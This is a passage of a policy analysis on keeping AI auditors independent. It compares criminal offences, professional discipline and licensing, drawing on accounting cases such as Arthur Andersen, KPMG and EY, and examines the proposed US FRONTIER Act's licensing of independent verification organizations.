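After Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which added two offences concerning records to the federal criminal code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Section 1519 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to knowingly destroy, alter or falsify a record with intent to obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the proper administration of any other federal matter. The section isn't limited to auditors, and Treasury & Risk's *The SOX Provision That Could Blindside Your Company* (2012) reported that corporate lawyers were increasingly concerned about it.

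Section 1520 is narrower, covering only accountants who audit companies with publicly traded securities. They must keep their working papers for five years, and anyone who knowingly and wilfully breaks that duty faces up to 10 years in prison. The prosecutor must show that the accountant deliberately broke the rule, but not that they meant to obstruct an investigation. The section is therefore useful against an auditor who destroys the only evidence of a motive.

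An AI evaluator who deleted messages to mislead a federal investigation could already face charges under section 1519. One who did it to mislead the Illinois Attorney General would have to be prosecuted under state law, unless a federal matter was also involved. Section 1520 doesn't apply to AI auditors. An equivalent for them would achieve little while Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking, because auditors can't be punished for destroying notes they weren't allowed to make.

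### Pressing, misleading or bribing an auditor

Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids a public company's directors and officers, and anyone acting under their direction, from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading its auditor to make the financial statements materially misleading. It is mainly a civil rule, and only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring civil proceedings to enforce it. But another section of the Act treats a breach as a violation of the Securities Exchange Act, which makes wilful violations a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

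British law punishes the client more severely than the auditor. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives an auditor misleading information faces up to two years in prison, according to the text of the law published by Better Regulation, while an auditor who knowingly signs a misleading report faces only a fine under section 507. The UK's Bribery Act 2010 allows up to 10 years in prison for anyone who offers or takes a payment meant to make someone perform a private job improperly, if people would expect that job to be done impartially.

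Australia also requires auditors to report attempts to unduly influence, interfere with or mislead them, according to ASIC's guide for auditors (2025).

It would be hard to use any of these laws against a developer that uses access to its models as pressure. Giving a stricter evaluator less access to the next model is not bribery, and the developer could usually find a respectable commercial reason for it, whereas offering an auditor $200,000 to remove a finding is bribery and probably leaves a record.

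### How often do prosecutors use these offences?

The best evidence comes from Australia and is discouraging. ASIC's *Building trust* (2025) reviewed 48 auditors and found that 15 had likely breached specific independence rules. Nine could not show that they had followed the rules on rotating auditors, five had prohibited relationships with clients, and one had provided a prohibited service. ASIC described the rules on rotation and prohibited relationships as unambiguous and longstanding. It had picked the 48 from about 2,900 registered auditors because their data suggested a higher risk, so the rate across the profession is probably lower.

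By the time ASIC published the review, it had led to five actions, none of them a prosecution. ASIC accepted three court-enforceable undertakings (formal promises) and one auditor's agreement to give up his registration. It also issued one infringement notice, a penalty that a firm can pay without going to court. Other ASIC inquiries were still under way, so criminal charges may yet follow.

One of these cases looks like about as clear an independence breach as possible. ASIC was concerned that an auditor had audited two related companies while also serving as their company secretary, and his appointment as auditor ran from 1992 to 2022. ASIC (2025) announced the cancellation of his registration. In a later case, ASIC (2026) objected to an auditor who had been a client's company secretary for 15 years, then did its internal audits, and then audited it for 19 consecutive years, and he too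 gave up his registration.

Prosecutions for bad audit work are only slightly more common. Australia's auditing standards became law in 2006, but the first criminal prosecution for breaking them came in 2021, according to CPA Australia's *Auditing standards failure leads to criminal conviction of auditors*. The defendants had audited Halifax, a failed financial services company. They pleaded guilty, and the court fined the lead auditor A$10,000 and his firm A$40,000, as ASIC's *Halifax auditor convicted and fined for audit breaches* (2021) reports.

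A year later, another auditor pleaded guilty and paid A$2,000 over his audit of Big Un, a listed company. ASIC's *Former auditor of Big Un Limited convicted* (2022) notes that the maximum penalty was A$10,500 at the time of the offence, and that since March 2019 an individual can go to prison for up to two years. The auditing standards require auditors to be independent, so prosecutors could use them against a conflict of interest. But when ASIC relied on them in a dispute over auditor rotation, it issued infringement notices rather than prosecuting. The auditor paid A$20,625, according to ASIC's *Head of audit at William Buck Victoria pays $20,625 penalty* (2024).

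No British prosecution under section 507 or section 1215 is well known. *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, an opinion piece from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, compares enforcement of the law against lying to auditors with Monty Python's dead parrot.

ASIC found plenty of likely breaches as soon as it looked for them, which suggests that prosecutions of auditors are rare for some reason other than deterrence. A regulator that can take away an auditor's registration within months, by agreement, has little reason to spend years on a trial that may end in a small fine. The criminal offence may still help if it makes auditors more willing to agree to give up their registration, though it's hard to tell from outside how much it does.

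### What happened to Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron failed. In 2000 Andersen had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services, so it had an obvious interest in keeping Enron happy. But prosecutors didn't charge it over that conflict of interest or over the accounts it had approved.

In October 2001, as Enron's losses emerged and the SEC began asking questions, Andersen's managers and lawyers reminded staff to follow the firm's document policy, which called for destroying papers it no longer needed. Andersen's Enron team shredded large numbers of documents, and stopped in November after the SEC served the firm with a subpoena. In March 2002 the Justice Department charged the firm itself with one count of obstruction, under a law against corruptly persuading others, in this case Andersen's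 own employees, to withhold documents from an official proceeding or alter them for use in one. A Houston jury convicted the firm that June after ten days of deliberation.

By then Andersen was already failing. Clients had been leaving for months because few public companies wanted an auditor under indictment, and the SEC does not let convicted felons practise before it. Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. In October the judge sentenced it to a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. The sentence had little effect because the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, had almost no business left.

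The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in May 2005, in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful". The Court held that the offence required consciousness of wrongdoing, and that prosecutors had to link the shredding to a particular proceeding. It didn't decide that Andersen was innocent, but the government chose not to retry the firm. David Duncan, the partner who ran the Enron audit, had pleaded guilty and testified against the firm, but he later withdrew his plea. The prosecution helped to destroy Andersen, but neither the firm nor Duncan was left with a conviction.

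Most of Andersen's staff and clients moved to other firms, so the country kept most of its auditors but lost one of the few firms able to audit the largest companies. In 2003 the US General Accounting Office found that the remaining four firms audited more than 78% of American public companies, which accounted for 99% of public companies' sales. Losing Andersen was bad for independence as well as competition. A large company that wanted to replace its auditor, and bought consulting from two of the other three firms, might have only one left to choose from.

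Prosecutors seem to have become wary of losing another large accounting firm. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four that remained, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters, and the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. Many observers thought the government feared reducing the four firms to three.

AI auditing would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model well. Indicting one could leave several developers without a qualified auditor, so a prosecutor would have good reason to charge the individuals responsible rather than the organisation.

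### Should AI auditors face criminal charges?

The best argument for criminal law is that it reaches people whom other sanctions miss. A lead auditor would have to serve a prison sentence herself, whereas an evaluator's donors or clients could cover a fine on the organisation. A conviction would also stay on her record if she moved to another evaluator or to a developer. A prosecutor could charge the developer's executive who offered her money, while a body that only licenses auditors could not punish him.

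Supporters can also point out that the state doesn't need an auditing profession to prosecute bribery or the destruction of records under section 1519. The offences written for auditors depend more on one, because section 507 relies on a professional body to determine who counts as an auditor, and the Australian cases against Halifax's auditors relied on detailed auditing standards. Illinois requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet settled what those are for a frontier model.

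That vagueness is a serious objection to a broad offence, because people should be able to tell in advance whether they are committing a crime. AB 1405's ban on relationships that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence leaves a lot to judgement. The Australian Act shows that a legislature can make such a standard criminal, but it also has a separate list of prohibited relationships. Some of its rules apply to an auditor's colleagues only if they did more than 10 hours of other work for the client during the audited period or in the year before. An AI statute could similarly name specific shares, loans, jobs and payments.

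Intent is also hard to prove, because an auditor who went easy on a developer can nearly always say that the model looked safe at the time, and experts will often disagree about whether it did. Strict liability removes the need to prove intent, but it also means convicting some people who did nothing dishonest. The Australian defence for good quality controls makes this less likely, but strict liability still seems better suited to small fines than to prison.

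Critics also worry that honest people will leave the field or never enter it. A specialist who could earn more at a developer might reasonably refuse to sign a report if a mistake could lead to a criminal investigation. There is little direct evidence on how many would refuse. The risk should be small if the law punishes only deliberate lies and concealment, although an honest auditor accused of lying might still have to pay for a lawyer.

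Auditors who stay could protect themselves by writing reports full of caveats and without a clear conclusion. Some caveats are useful, particularly a specific statement of what the developer refused to show the auditor, but a general warning that AI is unpredictable gives the reader no useful information. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring a definite conclusion on each question and making clear that an honest mistake is not a crime.

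### A narrow offence of hiding a conflict

Most of these objections are much weaker against an offence that punishes concealment. Suppose a developer secretly pays a lead auditor $200,000 for "consulting", and she knowingly leaves the payment out of the report's list of conflicts. The prosecutor would have to prove that the payment happened and that she knowingly failed to disclose it. The prosecutor would not have to show that it changed her findings, and the jury would not have to decide whether the model was safe.

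The reporting duties in the new laws would make such an offence easy to draft. Illinois already requires the audit report to disclose conflicts of interest, and California's AB 1405 requires the auditor to sign a statement that the audit met the statute's requirements. A legislature could make it a crime to lie in either document, and apply the same penalty to anyone at the developer who knowingly helped. It could also add a duty to keep working papers, modelled on section 1520, provided that it required developers to let auditors make them.

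Neither Illinois nor California has created an offence aimed at AI auditors, and even the vetoed SB 1047 relied on civil penalties. The pending federal FRONTIER Act, however, contains criminal penalties.

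## Would professional discipline protect auditor independence?

Professional discipline can punish careless or biased auditing that isn't a crime, but it would have little power over most AI evaluators today because they don't need a licence to test models. A researcher expelled from a professional body could keep testing models or take a job at a developer, probably for more money.

The best evidence on discipline comes from accountancy, where codes and tribunals are long established and regulators publish many of their decisions. Some of those decisions have ended careers. But before 2002, when American accountants mostly disciplined one another, they were lenient, and independent regulators still often take years to decide a case.

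### How a disciplinary case works

Several bodies can discipline an American accountant. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which accountants join voluntarily, writes a code of conduct and can expel members who break it. Expulsion doesn't take away the right to practise, because a state board of accountancy issues the licence. The SEC can also bar an accountant from practising before it, which rules out auditing public companies.

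In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) oversees company audits and disciplines accountants in cases that affect the public interest. It is independent of the accountancy bodies, so they don't control the profession's most serious cases.

A case usually begins when someone complains that an accountant has broken the code, or when an inspector or another regulator refers the matter. Most cases go no further. The FRC's *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) reports that it closed 41 initial assessments in the year to March 2026. The FRC took no further action in 28 of them, opened investigations in seven, and privately agreed improvements with the audit firm in the other six.

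Investigators then collect the audit file, emails and chat messages, and interview the people involved. The FRC has statutory powers to obtain this material when it investigates a company audit. Under its separate scheme for professional misconduct, it can compel only accountants and their firms to provide it, so the company they worked for can refuse.

Many accountants settle at this point. If they don't, the AICPA sends the case to a panel of its members, while the FRC sends it to an independent tribunal that typically includes lawyers and lay people as well as accountants. These bodies generally decide whether a breach more likely than not occurred, though some American states require clear and convincing evidence before a board can revoke a licence.

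The sanctions include reprimands, fines, compulsory training, bans on audit work and exclusion from the profession. An accountant can appeal an AICPA decision to a second panel, a UK decision to an appeal tribunal if the tribunal gives permission, and a state board or SEC decision to the courts. The FRC publishes the outcome whenever it imposes sanctions but sometimes withholds names.

One body's decision can also trigger another's. The SEC's power comes from Rule 102(e), set out in *Appearance and practice before the Commission* in the online federal regulations (eCFR). Under this rule, an accountant whose state licence is suspended or revoked immediately loses the right to practise before the SEC, even if an appeal is pending.

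### An auditor who depended on one client

King & King was a British accounting firm with six partners and an income of about £3.4 million. Between 2018 and 2020 it took on the audits of 144 companies in the GFG Alliance, a steel and energy group under common ownership. One partner, Milankumar Patel, was responsible for all of them. The group supplied 32.6% of the firm's revenue in its 2020 financial year and 40.9% in 2021, and Patel earned more than £400,000 from the work in both years.

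The firm had concluded that this did not threaten its independence, because no single audit brought in more than 10% of its income. The FRC called this approach "obviously flawed", since the companies were all connected. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by counting each model it tests for a developer as a separate client.

The FRC only had to show that Patel failed the test of independence in appearance, which it could do largely from fee records. It didn't have to prove that the money had changed his opinion on any of the accounts.

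According to the FRC's *Sanctions against King & King and Mr Milankumar Patel* (2026), Patel had to give up the £288,684 he had gained from the breaches and pay a fine of £37,500. He may not do any audit work for three years, and must wait another two years before applying to sign audits again. The firm was fined only about £52,000 after a discount for settling, but it also may not register to audit listed companies and other public-interest entities for five years.

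The FRC found poor audit work at King & King as well as fee dependence, but an earlier case concerned independence alone. In the FRC's *Outcome of disciplinary case against KPMG Audit Plc* (2015), the firm admitted breaking the ethical standards for auditors after a former KPMG partner became a non-executive director. A tribunal found that KPMG Audit had lacked adequate procedures for checking whether he might have been in the chain of command for the audit. The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG LLP and Nick Plumb* (2025) reports another case about KPMG's independence, this time in its audit of the agricultural and engineering company Carr's Group.

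### KPMG staff who misled inspectors

The FRC's inspectors regularly check a sample of audits. When they examined KPMG's audits of the software company Regenersis and the construction company Carillion, KPMG staff created meeting minutes and working papers for the inspections and gave them to the inspectors as if they dated from the audits.

An independent tribunal heard the case over five weeks in early 2022. The case was only about misleading the inspectors, and the FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022) stresses that nobody had accused the staff of misconduct in the audits themselves. A sixth auditor, Stuart Smith, settled just before the hearing, according to *The Executive Counsel to the FRC v KPMG*, an account of the case by the barristers' chambers QEB Hollis Whiteman.

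| Auditor | Exclusion from the profession | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Meehan, partner | 10 years | £250,000 |
| Alistair Wright | 8 years | £45,000 |
| Adam Bennett | 8 years | £40,000 |
| Richard Kitchen | 7 years | £30,000 |
| Stuart Smith (settled) | 3 years | £150,000 |
| Pratik Paw | None (severe reprimand) | None |

The FRC had asked for a 15-year ban and a £400,000 fine for Meehan, according to City AM's *KPMG faces record £14.4m fine after auditors misled watchdog during Carillion inspection*, but the tribunal was less severe. A ten-year exclusion is still a heavy penalty for an accountant. The tribunal also distinguished between the people involved, finding that Paw, a junior who had followed his manager's instructions to create false minutes, had acted without integrity but not dishonestly.

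KPMG itself paid £14.4 million, reduced from £20 million because it had reported the misconduct, cooperated and admitted liability. City AM's *Junior KPMG auditor 'should have questioned' manager's instructions, tribunal says* reports that the tribunal believed the matter might never have come to light if KPMG had not reported it. The tribunal called the firm's response impressive in its full report, which accompanied the FRC's *Disciplinary Tribunal Report following sanctions against KPMG LLP and others* (2022). The discount was probably worth giving, because a firm that expects the full penalty either way has little reason to confess.

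### Cheating in ethics exams

Most American states require accountants to pass an ethics exam before they get a licence. Between 2017 and 2021, 49 audit staff at Ernst & Young (EY) sent or received answer keys to these exams. Hundreds more cheated on the courses they needed to keep their licences, including some courses on ethics. Earlier, more than 200 of the firm's audit staff had exploited a software flaw that let them pass a test with as few as one correct answer.

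The SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022) also describes how the firm misled investigators. On June 19, 2019, the SEC asked EY about complaints of cheating. That day, an employee told a manager that a colleague had emailed him answers to an ethics exam. EY replied the next day without mentioning the tip, and didn't correct its answer even after its own investigation confirmed the cheating. The SEC learned of the cheating nine months later from another regulator.

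EY admitted the facts and paid $100 million. The SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022) describes this as the agency's largest penalty ever against an audit firm. The SEC relied partly on the AICPA code, which forbids acts "discreditable to the profession". It didn't find that EY lacked independence from any client, but the case is relevant because independence rules depend heavily on auditors' honesty about their own interests.

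EY also had to hire two outside consultants, one to review its policies and the other to review how it had misled the SEC. Because EY would be paying the consultants, the SEC barred it from dismissing them without permission, and they had to agree not to take other work from EY until two years after they finished. Legislators writing rules for AI audits could copy both restrictions.

The case gives less reason to think that discipline deters misconduct. Two days before the SEC wrote to EY, it had fined KPMG $50 million for misconduct that included cheating on training exams. EY's chair wrote to all American staff about that fine and warned them not to cheat. Afterwards, 91 of EY's audit staff still asked for, used or shared answer keys.

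### Why the threat works on accountants

Accountants fear exclusion from their professional body because they spend years qualifying for work that the law reserves for members. A British accountant who loses membership can still find a job, but can't sign a company's audit report. Employers who see the published decision may not want the accountant for other work either.

Someone who has already given up on the profession has less to fear from professional discipline. The FRC describes a former finance director who ignored its emails and phone calls, declined to arrange an interview, and didn't attend his hearing. The tribunal excluded him for a recommended five years and ordered him to pay about £70,000 in costs. The FRC then closed its investigation into the original accounting irregularities, partly because the SEC was already suing him over them in the United States.

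Discipline also needs standards that the accused should have known and people who can tell whether the work met those standards. Experienced auditors can often see that a file contains too little evidence, even when every statement in it is true. But fellow professionals can be too forgiving. Many EY staff who knew about the cheating said they kept quiet because they didn't want to get colleagues in trouble.

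### When American accountants regulated themselves

Until 2002 the American accounting profession wrote its own auditing standards and did much of its own policing. The AICPA ran the main disciplinary system alongside the state boards. From the late 1970s, firms that audited public companies reviewed one another's quality controls every three years. A Public Oversight Board funded by the firms' dues supervised these reviews.

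Peer reviews were supposed to find weak accounting firms, but the large firms had good reason to go easy on each other because they could expect to be reviewed in turn. Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and concluded that Andersen's quality controls gave reasonable assurance of meeting professional standards. The result became public about a month after Enron went bankrupt.

The AICPA was no stricter with individuals. In December 2001 the *Washington Post* reported that, over more than a decade, the institute had disciplined accountants in fewer than a fifth of the cases in which the SEC had already sanctioned them. The SEC had already done much of the investigating in those cases. The AICPA couldn't subpoena documents, and it usually paused its own inquiries while an accountant was fighting a lawsuit, which could take years.

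The funding arrangement failed over auditor independence. In January 2000, a consultant's report commissioned as part of an SEC settlement found more than 8,000 breaches of independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, mostly involving investments. Nearly half of the firm's partners had reported at least one breach of their own. The SEC wanted the Public Oversight Board to check the other large firms too, but the AICPA section that funded the board told the board it would not pay for those reviews.

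The board voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself, and later that year Congress gave oversight of public companies' auditors to a new body, the PCAOB. The people applying the profession's rules had depended on the firms they were supposed to police. A lack of rules can't explain the failure, since American accountants had licences, exams and a detailed ethics code throughout this period.

Taking discipline away from the profession reduces this problem but doesn't make cases quick. The cases the FRC settled in the year to March 2026 had taken 50 months on average, though two unusually complex cases raised that average. The King & King investigation took nearly four years. Since July 2026 the FRC has offered a faster procedure and larger discounts for people who admit breaches early, but it is too soon to know how much time this will save.

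### Could the same system discipline AI evaluators?

A few AI auditors could already face professional discipline. The AICPA code requires its members to act with integrity in all their professional services, so an accountant bound by the code who lied in an AI audit would be breaking it. Under AB 1405, California's Board of Accountancy would investigate an accountant who broke the state's independence rules. But many of the people best able to test a frontier model are machine-learning researchers or security specialists, who have no comparable licence. A new disciplinary tribunal could expel them only from a body they had chosen to join.

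Evaluators also have reputations to protect. In a field of a few hundred people, news that an evaluator had secretly taken money from a developer would spread quickly and might hurt the evaluator more than a formal reprimand. But informal punishment depends on people hearing about the breach, and contracts between developers and evaluators are mostly private. It also gives evaluators no hearing when a rumour is false, and a developer might quietly prefer an evaluator known to be accommodating.

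Enough people probably have the technical skill to judge an evaluator's work, but finding impartial ones would be difficult. Suppose a tribunal needed three experts to decide whether a METR evaluator had gone easy on Anthropic. It would have to exclude her current and recent colleagues and anyone who held Anthropic shares or hoped to work there. Staff at rival evaluators might gain from a finding against her, and staff at rival developers might want to hire her. Lay members and a legal chair would help with impartiality, but they would still need technical advice.

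Funding would be another problem. If 300 evaluators each paid $1,000 a year, their professional body would have $300,000. KPMG agreed to pay £3.95 million towards the FRC's costs in the inspection case alone. The FRC's enforcement team has 61 people, more than METR had in total. Developers could easily afford to make up the difference, but a disciplinary body that relied on them could end up like the Public Oversight Board. A levy required by law would be safer, because developers could not withhold it when they disliked a case.

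Delay might also do more harm in AI than in accounting. FRC settlements took 50 months on average. In that time, a conflicted auditor could sign four yearly reports under the Illinois Act, unless the tribunal could suspend her. By the time the tribunal decided her case, the developer might have withdrawn the models she had audited.

### Poor judgement that is not a crime

The strongest reason to want discipline anyway is that a lot of bad auditing is not criminal. An evaluator might spend two afternoons typing questions into a model, never give it the software tools that customers will use, and then report that it can't help with a serious cyberattack. She may believe this, or she may have avoided looking harder because she wants the next contract. A prosecutor would struggle to prove which, but a disciplinary panel could sanction her for the quality of the work without determining her motive.

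For accountants, Rule 102(e) covers intentional and reckless breaches of professional standards, and two kinds of negligence. One is a single instance of "highly unreasonable conduct" when the accountant knew, or should have known, that the matter needed extra scrutiny. The other is repeated unreasonable conduct that indicates a lack of competence. A single ordinary mistake is not grounds for discipline, which should reassure honest auditors.

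But each of these categories requires the accountant to have violated "applicable professional standards". The evaluator's lawyer would ask which standard required more than two afternoons of testing, or the use of software tools. Without an agreed standard, the panel would be punishing her for violating one it had made up afterwards.

The SEC had trouble with vague standards even in an established profession like accounting. Rule 102(e) originally did not explain what "improper professional conduct" meant for accountants. A federal appeals court found that the agency had not stated a clear test, as the SEC (1998) acknowledged when it proposed new wording. The SEC adopted the present definition that October in its *Amendment to Rule 102(e) of the Commission's Rules of Practice* (1998). The new definition came too late for its case against Michael Marrie and Brian Berry, two accountants whose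 audit predated it. In *Marrie v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2004, FindLaw), the court set aside the SEC's orders barring them, again because the standard had been unclear.

Rules on independence should be easier to settle than rules on testing. Experts may disagree for years about how hard an evaluator must try to draw out a dangerous capability, but they could still require her to disclose every payment from the developer, or limit how much of her firm's income comes from one company. A tribunal could apply those rules using bank records and contracts, much as the FRC used King & King's fees. The tribunal would still need some way to make her care about losing her membership.

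## Would licensing auditors protect their independence?

If evaluators needed a licence to work, they would care about losing it. But the threat of revocation only works if the regulator is willing to carry it out, and regulators have rarely shut down a large accounting firm or medical-device certifier. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on AI auditing, would license the organisations that assess the largest developers and rely mostly on revocation to keep them honest. Congress had not passed it by the beginning of December 2026.

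### From application to revocation

To get a licence, an auditor might have to show the regulator that it has qualified staff and sound methods, and that nobody in the AI industry owns it. It must then meet conditions, such as a limit on income from any one client, for as long as it holds the licence. The auditor reports regularly on its funding and staff, and inspectors check those reports against its files. If they find a breach, the regulator can order a correction, suspend the licence while it investigates, or revoke it.

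The later stages matter because an evaluator's independence can change quickly. A regulator that only checked applications would not find out if an evaluator that passed the entry test in January accepted $20 million in June from an investor that owns a large stake in a developer.

Registration schemes mostly have no entry test, and California's register of AI auditors won't have one either. Accreditation has a demanding entry test and regular reassessment, but it doesn't control who may work. A laboratory that loses its accreditation can carry on testing unless a law or its customers require accreditation. Governments often make accreditation a condition of a licence.

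### Who would need a licensed auditor

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, which the same sponsors had released as a draft in June.

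The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Only "very large" frontier developers would have to retain one. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

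An IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework and safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. It would report at least every six months. Developers would have to retain an IVO starting a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client, so having no IVOs available would delay the duty instead of putting every developer in breach.

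A separate yearly audit would check whether a developer had followed its own framework. It would also apply to "large" developers, with thresholds of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The rules on financial interests and fees are nearly the same as those in Illinois. The auditor would not need a licence, however, and so could not lose one for hiding a shareholding while doing this work.

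### What an IVO would have to show

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, including most of the rules on conflicts of interest. IVOs would have to report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts. Before issuing a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant has demonstrated its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" and that its plan for assessing developers is adequate.

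Requiring independence from the whole industry could exclude a firm that consults for one developer and wants to assess another. But the bill leaves each developer to retain its own IVO and doesn't name anyone else to pay, so IVOs would presumably depend on developers' fees. The Under Secretary would have to explain how an IVO paid by developers is independent of the industry. The bill's section on IVOs doesn't limit an IVO's income from one client or ban fees that depend on the result, though the regulations could do both.

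The reporting rules would close several gaps in the Illinois Act. An IVO must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and the lead assessor must certify that the IVO has no conflicts of interest. Officials can ask for the unredacted report and its supporting material, which the IVO must keep for at least five years. A developer may still impose security restrictions on an IVO, but they must be "narrowly tailored" to protecting confidential business information.

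Inspection is the weakest part of the cycle because the bill sets no schedule for inspecting IVOs, although the regulations could add one. The Under Secretary can order a further assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings.

### How an IVO could lose its licence

The regulations must list findings that require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. At a minimum, these are:

- a plan that is materially misleading or inaccurate
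- a departure from the plan that materially impairs the IVO's work
- a material change that compromises its independence from the AI industry
- inadequate risk mitigation in models that the IVO has verified
- methods that new technology has made obsolete
- failure to comply with the bill's obligations on IVOs

Under the fourth ground, an honest and independent IVO could lose its licence because a model it approved turned out to be too dangerous. It can keep the licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to make. This gives the IVO a good reason to report bad news to a client it would like to please, and also a reason to report every problem it can think of.

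The last ground for revocation is too blunt. Read literally, it would require revocation if an IVO submitted a report one day late. A regulator who must choose between revoking a licence and doing nothing may decide not to make the finding. The regulations could add milder steps, since the bill provides for rules on corrective action as well as loss of a licence, but the bill never mentions suspension.

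The bill specifies little about the procedure for revocation, beyond expert panels to advise the Under Secretary. Under existing federal law on administrative procedure, an agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it begins revocation, unless the breach was wilful or public safety requires faster action. An IVO that had secretly taken a developer's money would probably have no right to a chance to comply, because its breach would be wilful.

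### Who would pay the penalties?

The civil penalties apply to developers. A very large developer that fails to retain an IVO, or refuses it access, could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in to the scheme can sue.

The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission, but sets no fine for doing so. The Attorney General can seek an injunction to enforce the section on IVOs and could try to get one against an IVO, although this power appears under the heading "Developer violations".

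An IVO may report a developer's violations to the attorneys general, and must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill creates no matching channel for complaints about an IVO.

The bill's criminal penalties are for wilfully violating an emergency order, or wilfully directing, inducing or procuring a violation, and do not cover auditor independence. An emergency order lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation.

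However, an IVO's certificate would go straight to a federal official. Existing law makes it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter before a federal agency. A lead assessor who took an undisclosed payment from the developer and certified that there were no conflicts would probably be guilty of this crime. The bill would therefore come close to criminalising the hiding of conflicts without creating a new offence.

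### What changed after the June draft

The Great American AI Act was a 269-page discussion draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The comparison below uses the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* as its source for the draft's contents.

| | June draft | July bill |
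|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who needs an IVO | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers above the $5 billion revenue and $10 billion spending thresholds |
| Who checks compliance with the framework | A licensed IVO | A third party that needs no licence |
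| Money | $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from IVOs and developers | No sum authorised for licensing |
| State laws overridden | Those aimed at AI model development, for three years | New duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

Both versions protect IVOs from lawsuits. According to a summary by Trahan's office, the June draft made IVOs immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. The July bill keeps the immunity for losses that result from a catastrophic risk, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO that had assessed the model, even if the IVO had lied. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section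 Summary FRONTIER Act* does not mention the immunity.

There is a reasonable case for some protection from lawsuits. A single suit over a catastrophe would bankrupt an evaluator with 20 staff, and few would apply for a licence if they faced that risk. But the bill protects dishonest IVOs as well as careless ones whenever the loss is purely financial. If injured companies can't sue, the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences matters even more.

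### Supporters, critics and the bill's prospects

The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. By late November the sponsors were rewriting it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan published a summary of the changes on November 19, but not the full text.

Obernolte hopes the House will approve an AI bill before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). However, the bill the article describes would give CAISI $100 million a year, which is in the June draft but not in the FRONTIER Act as introduced. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act by January 3, the bill lapses and someone must reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in November, as Lau, Frame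 and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the IVO model, supports the bill. It favours having verifiers compete to improve their methods while the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work "does not hold up in the field". It also wants the government to be able to push developers to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

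Anthropic's 2026 policy framework suggests exploring a licensing system for evaluators but does not endorse the one in the FRONTIER Act. Dean Ball, who later joined the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. Under his proposal, private bodies authorised by government would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would gain protection from some lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act makes assessment compulsory for the largest developers and gives the legal protection to auditors rather than developers.

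Most of the criticism has been about state laws. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

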